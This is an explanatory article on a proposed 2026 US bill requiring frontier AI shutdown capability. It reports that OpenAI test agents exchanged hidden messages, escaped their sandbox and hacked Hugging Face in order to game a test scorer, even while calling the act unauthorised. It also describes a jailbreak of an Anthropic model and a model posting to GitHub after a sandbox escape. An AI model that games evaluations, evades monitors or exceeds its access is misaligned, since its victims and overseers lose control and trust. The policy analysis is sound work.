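# The AI Kill Switch Act: the 2026 US bill to require that frontier AI models can be shut down

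## The two events that led to the bill

The AI Kill Switch Act is a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives that would require the largest AI developers to keep the technical ability to stop their most powerful models. Developers would also have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order a company to slow down or shut off a model. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the bill as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, as co-sponsor.

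Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) described two events from that summer as background to the bill's launch. In July, models being tested at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. In June, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to withdraw its two newest models from all customers.

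### Models, weights and agents

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Training produces the model's weights, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes as "the billions of numbers that make up a model". Inference means running the trained model to produce answers or actions. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run inference, so stopping a model for good means stopping inference wherever a copy of the weights exists.

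With a hosted model, the developer and its cloud partners keep the weights in a small number of places, on computers they control. Users send requests over the internet, so the company can cut off one user or all of them. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and cannot recall the copies.

Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, ran into this difference while investigating the July break-in. Its staff first sent records of the attack to hosted frontier models for analysis, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines, where no other company's filters applied.

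An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or using websites, to carry out a task. A developer can start thousands of agents from a single model, each a separate run of the same weights. The Hugging Face breach involved two models and many hundreds of agents.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI tests how well its models can attack computer systems before it decides what safeguards a release needs. In one of these tests, ExploitGym, an agent must find and exploit a weakness in a piece of software. Success reveals a hidden string of characters, the "flag", which the agent submits as its answer. The agents work in a sandbox, an isolated computer that in this test had no direct internet access. OpenAI reduced its usual safeguards against hacking for the test to measure the most that the models could do. Some of the 898 tasks may have no solution. According to OpenAI's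 *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of them.

The first signs of trouble came during training in May, about two months before the break-in. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began leaving messages for one another in an internal software service, and some of them reached the internet. An OpenAI team observed both in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents working on ExploitGym. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff decided the test could continue.

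By 4 July the agents had overloaded the service until it stopped working. OpenAI rebuilt it, which also erased the messages, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the people in charge of the repair did not understand what the messages meant, although another team at the company had seen them in May. The company has since conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

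On 8 July agents again got out of the test environment and onto the internet. From 11 to 13 July they were inside Hugging Face's production systems, the machines that run its live service. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the start of the attack to a step between these, on 9 July. By OpenAI's account, an agent that day took control of an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and the agents later used it as a base.

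Most of the work came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally and never planned to release. OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for collaboration between agents. It was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that same month. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI's first public statement described the internal model as "an even more capable pre-release model", which suggested it would launch soon. The company corrected that impression a week later.

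The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and had access to more than a thousand transcripts. They counted about 1,200 agents exchanging messages, about 700 of which later took part in the attack.

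Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scoring program. OpenAI had said at first that its models were looking for the test's solutions and had inferred that Hugging Face might store them. But the agents already had a way to produce the flag for any task without solving it. They had concluded from the published paper on ExploitGym that the scoring program would also check how an agent had obtained its flag. OpenAI's own version of the program made no such check, so the break-in was unnecessary for fooling it.

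The transcripts also suggest that the agents recognised they were doing something wrong. In written reasoning that came out in August, agents described the attack as unauthorised and outside the scope of their task, but carried on. Forlini had suggested in July, before OpenAI shared any transcripts with outsiders, that the models might not have counted the work as cheating.

#### What the agents reached

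Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, the keys and passwords that its services use. It found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on its platform, and it checked its own software packages and found them clean. At the time of the report, it was still investigating whether the intruder had accessed any customer or partner data.

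According to later figures from OpenAI, reported by Axios, the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack achieved nothing. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, pointed out that the agent issued every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result.

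Hugging Face was the main victim, but the agents also used accounts on four other online services. Modal's customer lost control of its application, though Modal's own platform was not compromised. By 19 July the agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says the episode did not affect its products or customer data.

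#### Disclosure and withdrawal

Hugging Face caught the intrusion with its own detection system, which uses AI to separate real alarms from noise. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. It attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system but did not know whose model the agents used. According to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

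On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity in its research systems, and the company began halting the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July it connected the activity to Hugging Face. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said publicly that its models were responsible.

Accounts differ on who first alerted OpenAI. The company wrote in its statement of 21 July that its own security team had discovered the activity. That fits the alarm of 19 July, which concerned strange behaviour on OpenAI's own network, better than it fits the break-in at Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives a different account, based on a talk by OpenAI at the Black Hat security conference in August. In that version, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials during its investigation and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done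 so because the attacker had used them. OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were looking at the same incident.

The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives much the same account, and adds that Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. So OpenAI noticed by itself that its agents were misbehaving, and Hugging Face helped it learn what they had done. By then the intrusion had been over for a week, a delay that matters for any law that relies on companies to detect their own incidents.

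Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said of OpenAI, "We strongly believe there was no malicious intent", as quoted in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI took the internal model out of use in stages. By 23 July, the day Lieu introduced his bill, staff reported that they had stopped all work with that family of models and locked away the weights. On 25 July the company stopped all training and inference for the model and others derived from it. On 29 July it shut down one more version from the same family, which it had just identified.

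On 20 July OpenAI had described a separate incident in which another unreleased model escaped its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* mentions. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had hacked real systems during testing.

### The June export-control order

The earlier event had nothing to do with an AI system escaping anyone's control. It concerned what people might do with one.

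On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, including filters that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to export either model or make it available to a foreign national. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the order as covering foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

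Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), based on a copy of the letter, reports that Lutnick acted because officials feared that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply. It relied on a power over emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, and also questions whether using a hosted model counts as an export at all.

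The order concerned foreigners, but it took effect at once, and Anthropic "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Within hours the company had disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

#### The dispute over the flaw

The letter stemmed from a report by researchers at Amazon, which is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the concerns with the White House.

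David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave the government's side. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said a trusted partner had demonstrated a grave weakness that amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and issued the export order reluctantly, as a last resort, after Anthropic refused.

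Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. On the day of the order, it said that the technique had uncovered a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Its 30 June statement added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic said that every other model it tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

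The two descriptions of the flaw are hard to reconcile. Anthropic is more specific, naming the models it tested and what they did, while Sacks only characterises the flaw. But Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in getting its product back on the market. It also cites researchers on the government's side, at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, who tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the fix and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

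An existing dispute between Anthropic and the government made the order harder to interpret. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Some observers saw the order as a continuation of that dispute. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

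#### The return of the models

The Commerce Department lifted the controls in two steps. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a letter of 26 June that let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to named organisations without a licence. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively and deal with them, according to a letter from Lutnick that DW quotes via Reuters. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but refuses harmless programming requests more often.

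Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, had already used the phrase "kill switch" in mid-June to describe the practical effect of the Commerce letter. He argued that if the federal government intended to switch frontier models on and off, Congress would have to write the standards and the procedure.

### The date on the draft

The AI Kill Switch Act was drafted before the Hugging Face breach became public, although Lieu introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted that its models were involved. Lieu said that day that AI systems "can go rogue". Every page of the draft on his section of the U.S. House of Representatives website is stamped "July 13, 2026 (1:07 p.m.)". The intrusion was just ending that afternoon. Hugging Face disclosed it three days later, and OpenAI did not yet know of its models' involvement when the draft was stamped.

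The Hugging Face breach therefore explains the timing of the launch and the attention it got, but it cannot explain what the bill says. The wording that determines whether the bill would cover such an incident was written before anyone in Congress could have read about the breach. The June order could have influenced the drafting, since it was widely reported and came a month before the text was stamped, but the text refers to neither event.

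## What the bill would require of companies and let the government order

The draft that Lieu posted on the U.S. House of Representatives website would add one new section, 2220F, to the Homeland Security Act of 2002. The official House record lists the bill introduced on 23 July under the same long title as the draft. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), which links to the introduced text, gives the same main deadlines and sums.

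The new section would go in the part of the Act that governs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the branch of Homeland Security that works to protect computer networks and infrastructure. The Secretary of Homeland Security would hold the formal powers and act through CISA's director. The duties would apply to "covered entities", broadly companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a very expensive AI model they offer to others. Another key term is "covered incident", which means a serious event such as a model resisting shutdown or hiding its actions from the software that monitors it.

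### The rules CISA would write

The bill would direct the Secretary to write a rule requiring companies to build a kill switch and report incidents, rather than imposing those requirements itself. The Secretary would have to do this within 90 days of the bill becoming law and again every year after that. On the same timetable, the Secretary would have to update the definitions of the companies and models that the law covers.

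Ninety days is a short time for a federal rule. An agency normally publishes a proposal, gives the public time to comment and responds to the comments before the rule becomes final, and the draft contains no exemption from that process. The draft also sets no compliance date for companies, so CISA would have to choose one. Companies would have no duty under this law to maintain a shutdown capability or report anything until the rule took effect.

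Yearly renewal makes sense for the definitions because computing prices and company revenues change. It is less clear whether CISA would rewrite the shutdown rule's technical requirements each year as models change or just reissue them.

The emergency power does not depend on either rule. On a literal reading, the Secretary could order a company to shut down a model on the day the bill became law, at least three months before CISA had to require companies to have that ability.

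Within 180 days, CISA would also have to publish voluntary standards for shutting down a model. That deadline falls three months after the one for the binding rule, so companies might have to build their shutdown systems before seeing the government's advice. Following the voluntary standards would not guarantee compliance with the rule, because nothing in the draft connects the two.

### The four actions

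Under the rule, a company would have to keep the technical ability to do four things:

- stop inference;
- end users' access to the model;
- suspend access for an account, a user or a "use pattern" that the company or the Secretary has identified as a risk;
- shut the model down.

The draft doesn't define "shut down", although it lists shutting down separately from stopping inference. One plausible difference is that a company can stop inference temporarily, while shutting a model down means taking it out of service. In its rule, CISA would have to settle what the difference is and whether shutting down a model includes the versions the company has derived from it. When OpenAI shut down its internal model after the Hugging Face breach, it missed one version for four days.

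The ability to suspend particular users has the most detailed wording. A use pattern might be a stream of similar requests from many accounts, all asking for help to attack the same kind of server. The grounds for suspension are a risk of a covered incident or a violation of the law or of the company's own terms of service. The last two cover ordinary misuse by people, a much lower threshold than for an emergency order. But the rule would only have to require that a company be able to suspend such accounts. The draft does not clearly oblige a company to suspend an account because the Secretary has named it, and it expressly lets the Secretary give companies orders only in the emergency provisions.

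When the June export-control order came, Anthropic was able to switch off its two models for everybody but could not tell foreign users from American ones. The bill would require a company to be able to cut off an account that someone had already identified, but sorting all users by nationality is not one of the four actions it lists. A company that met every requirement in the bill could therefore still have been in Anthropic's position on 12 June.

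Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that AI companies already have their own safeguards, access controls and monitoring. The bill would legally require them to be able to intervene, but the draft does not require a company to test its shutdown system, or show CISA that it works, before an incident. CISA could perhaps add such tests through its rule, and it could investigate a company it suspected of having no working system.

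### The graduated response

The draft lists several measures a company can take short of turning a model off. It calls them a "graduated deployment-corrections framework" and describes them as matched to how severe and immediate a risk is.

The mildest measure is throttling. A company can slow a model down, limit how many people use it or give it less computing power. A throttled agent still works but takes fewer actions per hour, which gives the people watching it more time to notice a problem. The next measure is to disable or restrict one capability. For example, a developer might stop a model from running code or opening websites but let it keep answering questions. Suspension and shutdown come next.

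The last measure on the list is a way to limit the harm from the others. The company would move businesses and public services that depend on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. Customers could do something similar in June, when Anthropic's older models stayed available. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a power network that relies on the model.

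Under the draft, the Secretary "shall by rule require" the four actions and, when writing that rule, "shall consider" requiring a capability based on the graduated framework. The Secretary would have to weigh that capability but could decide against requiring it. CISA could therefore comply by issuing a rule that covered the four actions and left out throttling, disabling single capabilities and moving to a backup.

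The sponsors describe the bill in firmer terms than its text supports. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says the bill would "authorize and establish a graduated response framework" and that developers would keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" a system. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) gives a similar list. But the bill lists throttling only among the measures for the Secretary to consider, not among the four actions that the rule must cover.

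Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*, goes further and calls the response "graduated by design: restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". The draft doesn't require that sequence. An emergency order has to be proportionate, which would make a shutdown hard to defend after a minor incident, but after a grave one the Secretary could order a shutdown without first trying anything milder. Lieu's contrast between the bill and the June order is better supported. He says the June order left the government no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. The bill would at least let the Secretary choose something in between.

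If CISA decides not to require throttling and the Secretary later orders a slowdown in response to an incident, the company may have no good way to obey, because no rule required it to build the controls. It could stop the model completely, but a graduated response is supposed to avoid that.

The framework would also apply earlier than the emergency order. It would operate when there is evidence of a "credible risk" of a covered incident, so a company might throttle a model before anything serious had happened. The Secretary can issue an order only after an incident. If CISA left the framework out of its rule, the bill would require no action at the earlier stage.

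### Incident reports

A company would have to report a covered incident to the Secretary of Homeland Security within 15 days after it "becomes aware" of the incident, however long ago the incident took place. The draft does not say how hard a company must look for incidents or what a report must contain. CISA could specify both in the rule.

The Hugging Face breach shows how the bill's reporting deadline would work, assuming it would cover such an incident. OpenAI connected its own models to the break-in on 20 July, so it would have had until 4 August to report. It went public two weeks before that deadline. But the deadline depends on when a company becomes aware of an incident, which is harder to determine. If one OpenAI team's sighting of agents on the internet in late May counted as awareness, a report would have been due in mid-June, several weeks before the break-in. If awareness required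 someone at the company to understand what the agents had done, no report would have been due until the break-in was over.

Reports would go to the government, not to the public. The draft exempts non-public information that companies submit from the Freedom of Information Act, the federal law that lets people request government records, and from similar state, local and tribal laws. Companies have reason to want this, since a candid report might describe a weakness that an attacker could use. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu says the reporting duty would ensure that "we actually learn from failures". Under the draft, mainly Homeland Security staff would learn from them. CISA would have no duty to publish summaries or warn other AI companies, and Congress would be sure to hear of an incident only if the Secretary responded with an emergency order.

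### The emergency order

Before issuing an order, the Secretary, acting through CISA's director, must determine that a covered incident "has occurred". Before making that determination, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, but neither would have a veto. This consultation is still more than the law required in June, when the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic without any review by other agencies.

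Under the draft, the Secretary could not issue an order against a dangerous model that had not yet been involved in a covered incident. This makes the power narrower than some descriptions suggest. Politico wrote that the department could act on models "that the government deems too dangerous", and Lieu writes of a model that "poses a catastrophic risk". The Secretary would not have to wait for the company's own report and could act on information from a customer, a victim or an intelligence agency. The draft sets no standard of proof for the finding and does not require the Secretary to give the company written reasons.

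After making the finding, the Secretary can order "action proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". That action "may include" any of the four actions that companies must be able to take. The word "include" suggests that the list is open, so the Secretary could also order a company to slow a model down or disable one of its functions. The draft sets no deadline for carrying out the action, though the order itself presumably would.

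The company would have three further duties, each to be done "as soon as practicable":

- preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, meaning the data that the system records automatically about its own operation;
- notify operators and users of the order and how it might affect them, as far as it practicably can;
- confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order.

The company would have to keep the weights of a model it shut down, so investigators could study the model afterwards, and the company could put it back into service if the government allowed. The logs would also help investigators. OpenAI's repair work in early July erased the messages that its agents had left for one another. The duty to preserve evidence would not have prevented that, because it begins only when an order arrives, and by then a company may already have spent days on repairs.

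Under the draft, once the company confirms that it has obeyed, the Secretary must verify this through an audit, a review of telemetry, an on-site inspection or another kind of forensic review. If the company never sent a confirmation, this check would not be required, but CISA could still investigate under its general power.

The Secretary must also report the incident to Congress, including the finding behind the order, the actions ordered and the company's name. The bill sets no deadline for this report. It also sets no end date for the order and no procedure for renewing or lifting it. The government could choose to lift an order, as the Commerce Department did with the June controls on Anthropic's models. Otherwise, the company would have to win an appeal.

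### Reconsideration and court review

A company that objects to an order would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary, acting through CISA's director as with the original order, would then have five days to decide. If no decision came, the request would count as refused, so the company would have an answer within a week of the order, though possibly without an explanation.

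The company can also challenge the order in court by filing a petition with the United States Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit within 60 days of the order. The draft doesn't require the company to ask the Secretary for reconsideration first, so it could file on the day of the order. If it does ask and the Secretary refuses, the 60 days still run from the order.

Going directly to an appeals court, which normally works from the agency's written record, skips the trial court, where a judge could hear witnesses. When the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in two letters signed on the same day, the company challenged one designation directly in a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, and the other before a federal trial judge in California, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

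The draft sets no deadline for the court's decision. It rules out an automatic pause of the order while the Secretary reconsiders it, but has no such rule for court review. A company would probably ask the judges to suspend the order during the case, as litigants against federal agencies often do. That request could matter more than the final judgment to a company whose profitable model has been switched off.

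### Penalties and investigations

For most violations, such as having no working shutdown capability or failing to report an incident on time, the draft sets a maximum civil penalty of $2 million for each day the violation continues. For violations of the emergency provisions, the maximum is $20 million a day.

Roll Call describes the higher penalty as applying to failure to comply with a shutdown order. It also applies to the duties to preserve weights and telemetry, notify users and confirm compliance, because they are in the same subsection. A company that turned its model off at once but deleted the logs could also face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

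The Secretary would impose either penalty after giving the company reasonable notice and the opportunity for a hearing. In setting the amount, the Secretary would have to consider how serious the violation was, how long it lasted, how much the company was to blame, and whether it had broken the law before, made good-faith efforts to comply, or voluntarily disclosed the violation. The Secretary would also have to consider any other factor "that justice may require", which leaves wide discretion below the maximum. The bill sets no minimum penalty and no cap on the total.

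At the maximum of $20 million a day, a company that defied an order for 25 days would face $500 million in fines, equal to the yearly revenue that brings a company under the law. A full year of maximum fines would total $7.3 billion, so a developer whose model brought in more than that a year would take in more each day by leaving it on than the government could fine it.

The draft also provides for enforcement without monetary penalties. The Secretary can refer a violation to the Attorney General, who can ask a federal district court for "appropriate relief". That would presumably include an injunction ordering the company to turn the model off, and a company that ignored it would be in contempt of court. A referral can also come before a violation if the Secretary believes one is about to happen. The bill creates no criminal offence, whereas Lutnick threatened both criminal and civil penalties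 in his June letter to Anthropic.

The bill would let CISA question people under oath and subpoena testimony or documents. The agency could investigate inside the United States and, where other laws allow, abroad. The draft does not limit these powers to the period after an incident, so CISA could use them before one to find out whether a company has a working shutdown capability.

One clause could weaken these provisions. Under it, a minor violation, or "a technical defect that results in a violation", does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. The clause is sensibly meant to spare companies a fine for a late form or a small software fault, but it does not require a technical defect to be small, and it applies to the whole section, including emergency orders. A company whose kill switch failed when the Secretary ordered a shutdown might argue that the failure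 was a technical defect and that it had 30 days to repair it. A court might well reject that reading, since it would defeat the purpose of an emergency order. Congress could remove the doubt by limiting the clause to minor defects or by excluding emergency orders from it.

### An invented case, from incident to court

Suppose the bill's rules are in force and a developer called Calder is large enough to be covered. A freight company uses Calder's hosted model to plan shipments. On 1 March, Calder's engineers discover that the model has been hiding some of its actions from their monitoring software. This is a covered incident, and Calder has until 16 March to report it.

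Calder decides to finish its own investigation first. The freight company, which has noticed strange shipments, contacts CISA on 5 March. At noon on 8 March, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security finds that a covered incident has occurred and orders Calder to stop all inference by midnight. Calder must also preserve the weights and logs, tell its customers and confirm when it has finished.

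Calder thinks the order is excessive because only one customer has had a problem. It has until noon on 10 March to ask for reconsideration, and it files that morning. The Secretary then has until 15 March to decide but doesn't answer, so under the law the request counts as refused on that date. Calder must keep the model off throughout.

Instead, Calder keeps the model running from 9 March until the end of 18 March, though it preserves the logs and notifies its customers. It then stops inference and confirms that it has done so, and CISA sends inspectors to check. At up to $20 million a day, the maximum penalty for ten days of noncompliance is $200 million.

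Calder also forgets about its incident report and files it early on 20 March. The report is late for all of 17, 18 and 19 March, which could add as much as $6 million at the lower rate. The Secretary would have to offer Calder a hearing before imposing either sum, and could choose a smaller amount. Calder could point out that it protected the evidence and kept its customers informed, but it also knowingly disobeyed the order.

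If Calder had tried to obey on 8 March and a software fault had kept the model running for the same ten days, it would have had a much better case, because it could have argued that it corrected a technical defect within 30 days and owed nothing for the delay.

Calder has until 7 May, 60 days after the order, to petition the D.C. Circuit. If it waited for the Secretary's answer on 15 March before preparing its case, it would lose seven of those days. If it files on time and the court decides that the Secretary should have ordered it to cut off one customer rather than all of them, Calder could switch the model back on. The draft contains no rule on whether Calder would still owe a penalty for disobeying an order that the court later set aside.

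## Which companies, models and incidents the bill covers

The invented case assumed that the law applied to Calder and that its model's behaviour was a covered incident. Real companies and events fit the definitions less clearly. A very large model can fall outside the law because only its developer uses it, and a break-in at another company can fall outside because it began as a test.

### The size of the model and the company

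The draft on the U.S. House of Representatives website defines a "covered technology" as an AI system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at the prevailing US price of cloud computing, which the Secretary of Homeland Security determines. The threshold doesn't depend on what the developer paid, so owning the chips or getting a discount from an investor would not bring a model below it.

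A "covered entity" is a company that meets three conditions:

- It operates a covered technology, or a system that incorporates one.
- It makes the technology available to a third party through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it took in at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The bill could cover a company that did not develop the model it uses. A software company that earned $500 million from a service built on someone else's model could qualify, and CISA's rule would then require it to be able to stop inference. The company could cut off its own customers, but the model would keep running for everyone else.

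Revenue from a model is easy to measure when a company sells subscriptions or charges for each use, but much harder to measure when the model is part of a free product funded by advertising. The draft has no method for working out how much of that advertising revenue comes from the model.

The draft also exempts a company that operates or offers a covered technology for "personal, academic, or non-commercial utilization only". A university that trained a huge model for research would not need this exemption, since it would probably not meet the revenue test. The clause could matter more to a commercial developer that keeps one model for internal research. A court might accept that the research model is exempt. The developer might also claim that this one model exempts the whole company, because the clause refers to "a covered technology", but a court would be unlikely to accept that.

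CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, a commentary that opposes the bill, calls revenue and computing power a poor proxy for how dangerous a rogue agent is. The two measures are practical in that a company can predict its computing costs before it trains a model, and officials can check revenue without testing anything. But the objection looks stronger given how much training the $100 million would pay for.

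### What $100 million of computing buys

Training a model takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations, and regulators have usually counted those instead of dollars. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, which is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 operations on chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the rating of Nvidia's H100 for 16-bit arithmetic. If the chips reach only 40 per cent of that speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data, each performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour. The training would then take about 69 million chip-hours, or 58 days on 50,000 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost $139 million, and the bill would cover the model.

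The result changes a good deal with the assumptions. Using less precise 8-bit arithmetic roughly doubles a chip's speed. The last row assumes a newer chip that can perform 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second, again running at 40 per cent of that speed.

| Assumed chip and hourly rent | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit, $2 | $139 million | 7.2 × 10^25 |
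| H100, 16-bit, $3 | $208 million | 4.8 × 10^25 |
| H100, 8-bit, $2 | $69 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| Newer chip, 16-bit, $4 | $123 million | 8.1 × 10^25 |

The threshold is therefore somewhere near 10^26 operations, and many of the best current models are below it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A passage from his article, quoted on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), adds that many used "considerably less".

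Under the first set of assumptions, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations cost $69 million, so the bill does not cover it. If the rent is $3 an hour, the same model cost $104 million and the bill covers it. CISA could therefore decide whether the bill covers such a model by choosing which cloud price to treat as the prevailing one.

Kaplan's statement does not rule out larger models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, noted that Mythos and Fable could still have used more than 10^26 operations, and guessed that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 used less. If he is right, the bill would probably cover the models that the government acted against in June, but it might not cover Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company during a test this year.

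The draft may also count more computing power than these calculations include. It refers to the computing power used to develop a system, which is broader than the final training run and could include failed experiments, small trial versions and the generation of training data. According to backslashN, Anthropic has clarified that its figure includes the training that follows the first and largest stage, but the figure still covers only the training of the finished model. If CISA counted experiments as well, many more models would cross the threshold. Developers would object that one experiment often serves several models, and CISA would have to decide how to divide its computing power among them.

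A dollar threshold also allows more computation as computing gets cheaper. If the hourly rent in the first row fell to $1, a developer could use 1.44 × 10^26 operations before reaching $100 million. Developers are also learning to get more out of each operation, and Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to such improvements. So a model as capable as one the bill covers today could fall outside it in a few years, unless CISA lowered the figure in its annual update. The draft doesn't specify whether to use the price at the time of training or the current price. If the current price applies, a model could lose coverage while still in use.

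### Last year's revenue from this year's model

The revenue test requires a company to have earned $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means one particular model, a model launched this year cannot qualify, because it earned nothing last year.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On the single-model reading, the bill could not have applied to Fable 5 before 1 January 2027, and then only if the model had earned $500 million in its first seven months. A model released in November that earned $300 million by New Year would not be covered at any point in the following year, even if it earned billions then. Frontier models don't stay new for long, and by September Anthropic was already comparing Mythos 5 with a successor, Mythos 5.1. Many models would therefore not be covered during their most important months, and companies would become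 subject to the law for models that customers were already leaving.

Published summaries of the bill differ on which revenue counts toward its $500 million threshold. Tom's Hardware describes companies that earn at least $500 million a year from "a model" whose training cost more than $100 million. A news report republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026) describes AI companies that generate at least $500 million annually, which suggests that revenue from all their models counts together.

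The words "such technology" refer back to the singular "a covered technology", which favours the single-model reading. But under federal law, singular words include the plural unless the context shows otherwise. The draft also requires a company to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", which makes sense if one company can have several. Adding up the revenue from all of a company's covered models is therefore a defensible reading, and the only one under which the bill applies to new frontier models when they come out.

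The choice of reading also determines whether the bill covers models that a company keeps to itself. Under the single-model reading it never does, because an unreleased model has no outside users or revenue. Under the company-wide reading, OpenAI would qualify because of the models it sells, and the law would apply to all its models that passed the $100 million test. That would include the internal model that carried out most of the Hugging Face breach, if training it cost enough. Broadband Breakfast takes the narrower view that the bill covers only systems a company offers to third parties.

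### The four kinds of covered incident

The bill would require reports, and allow emergency orders, for four kinds of event:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a model down, or interference with one;
- conduct by a model that a developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by a model of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
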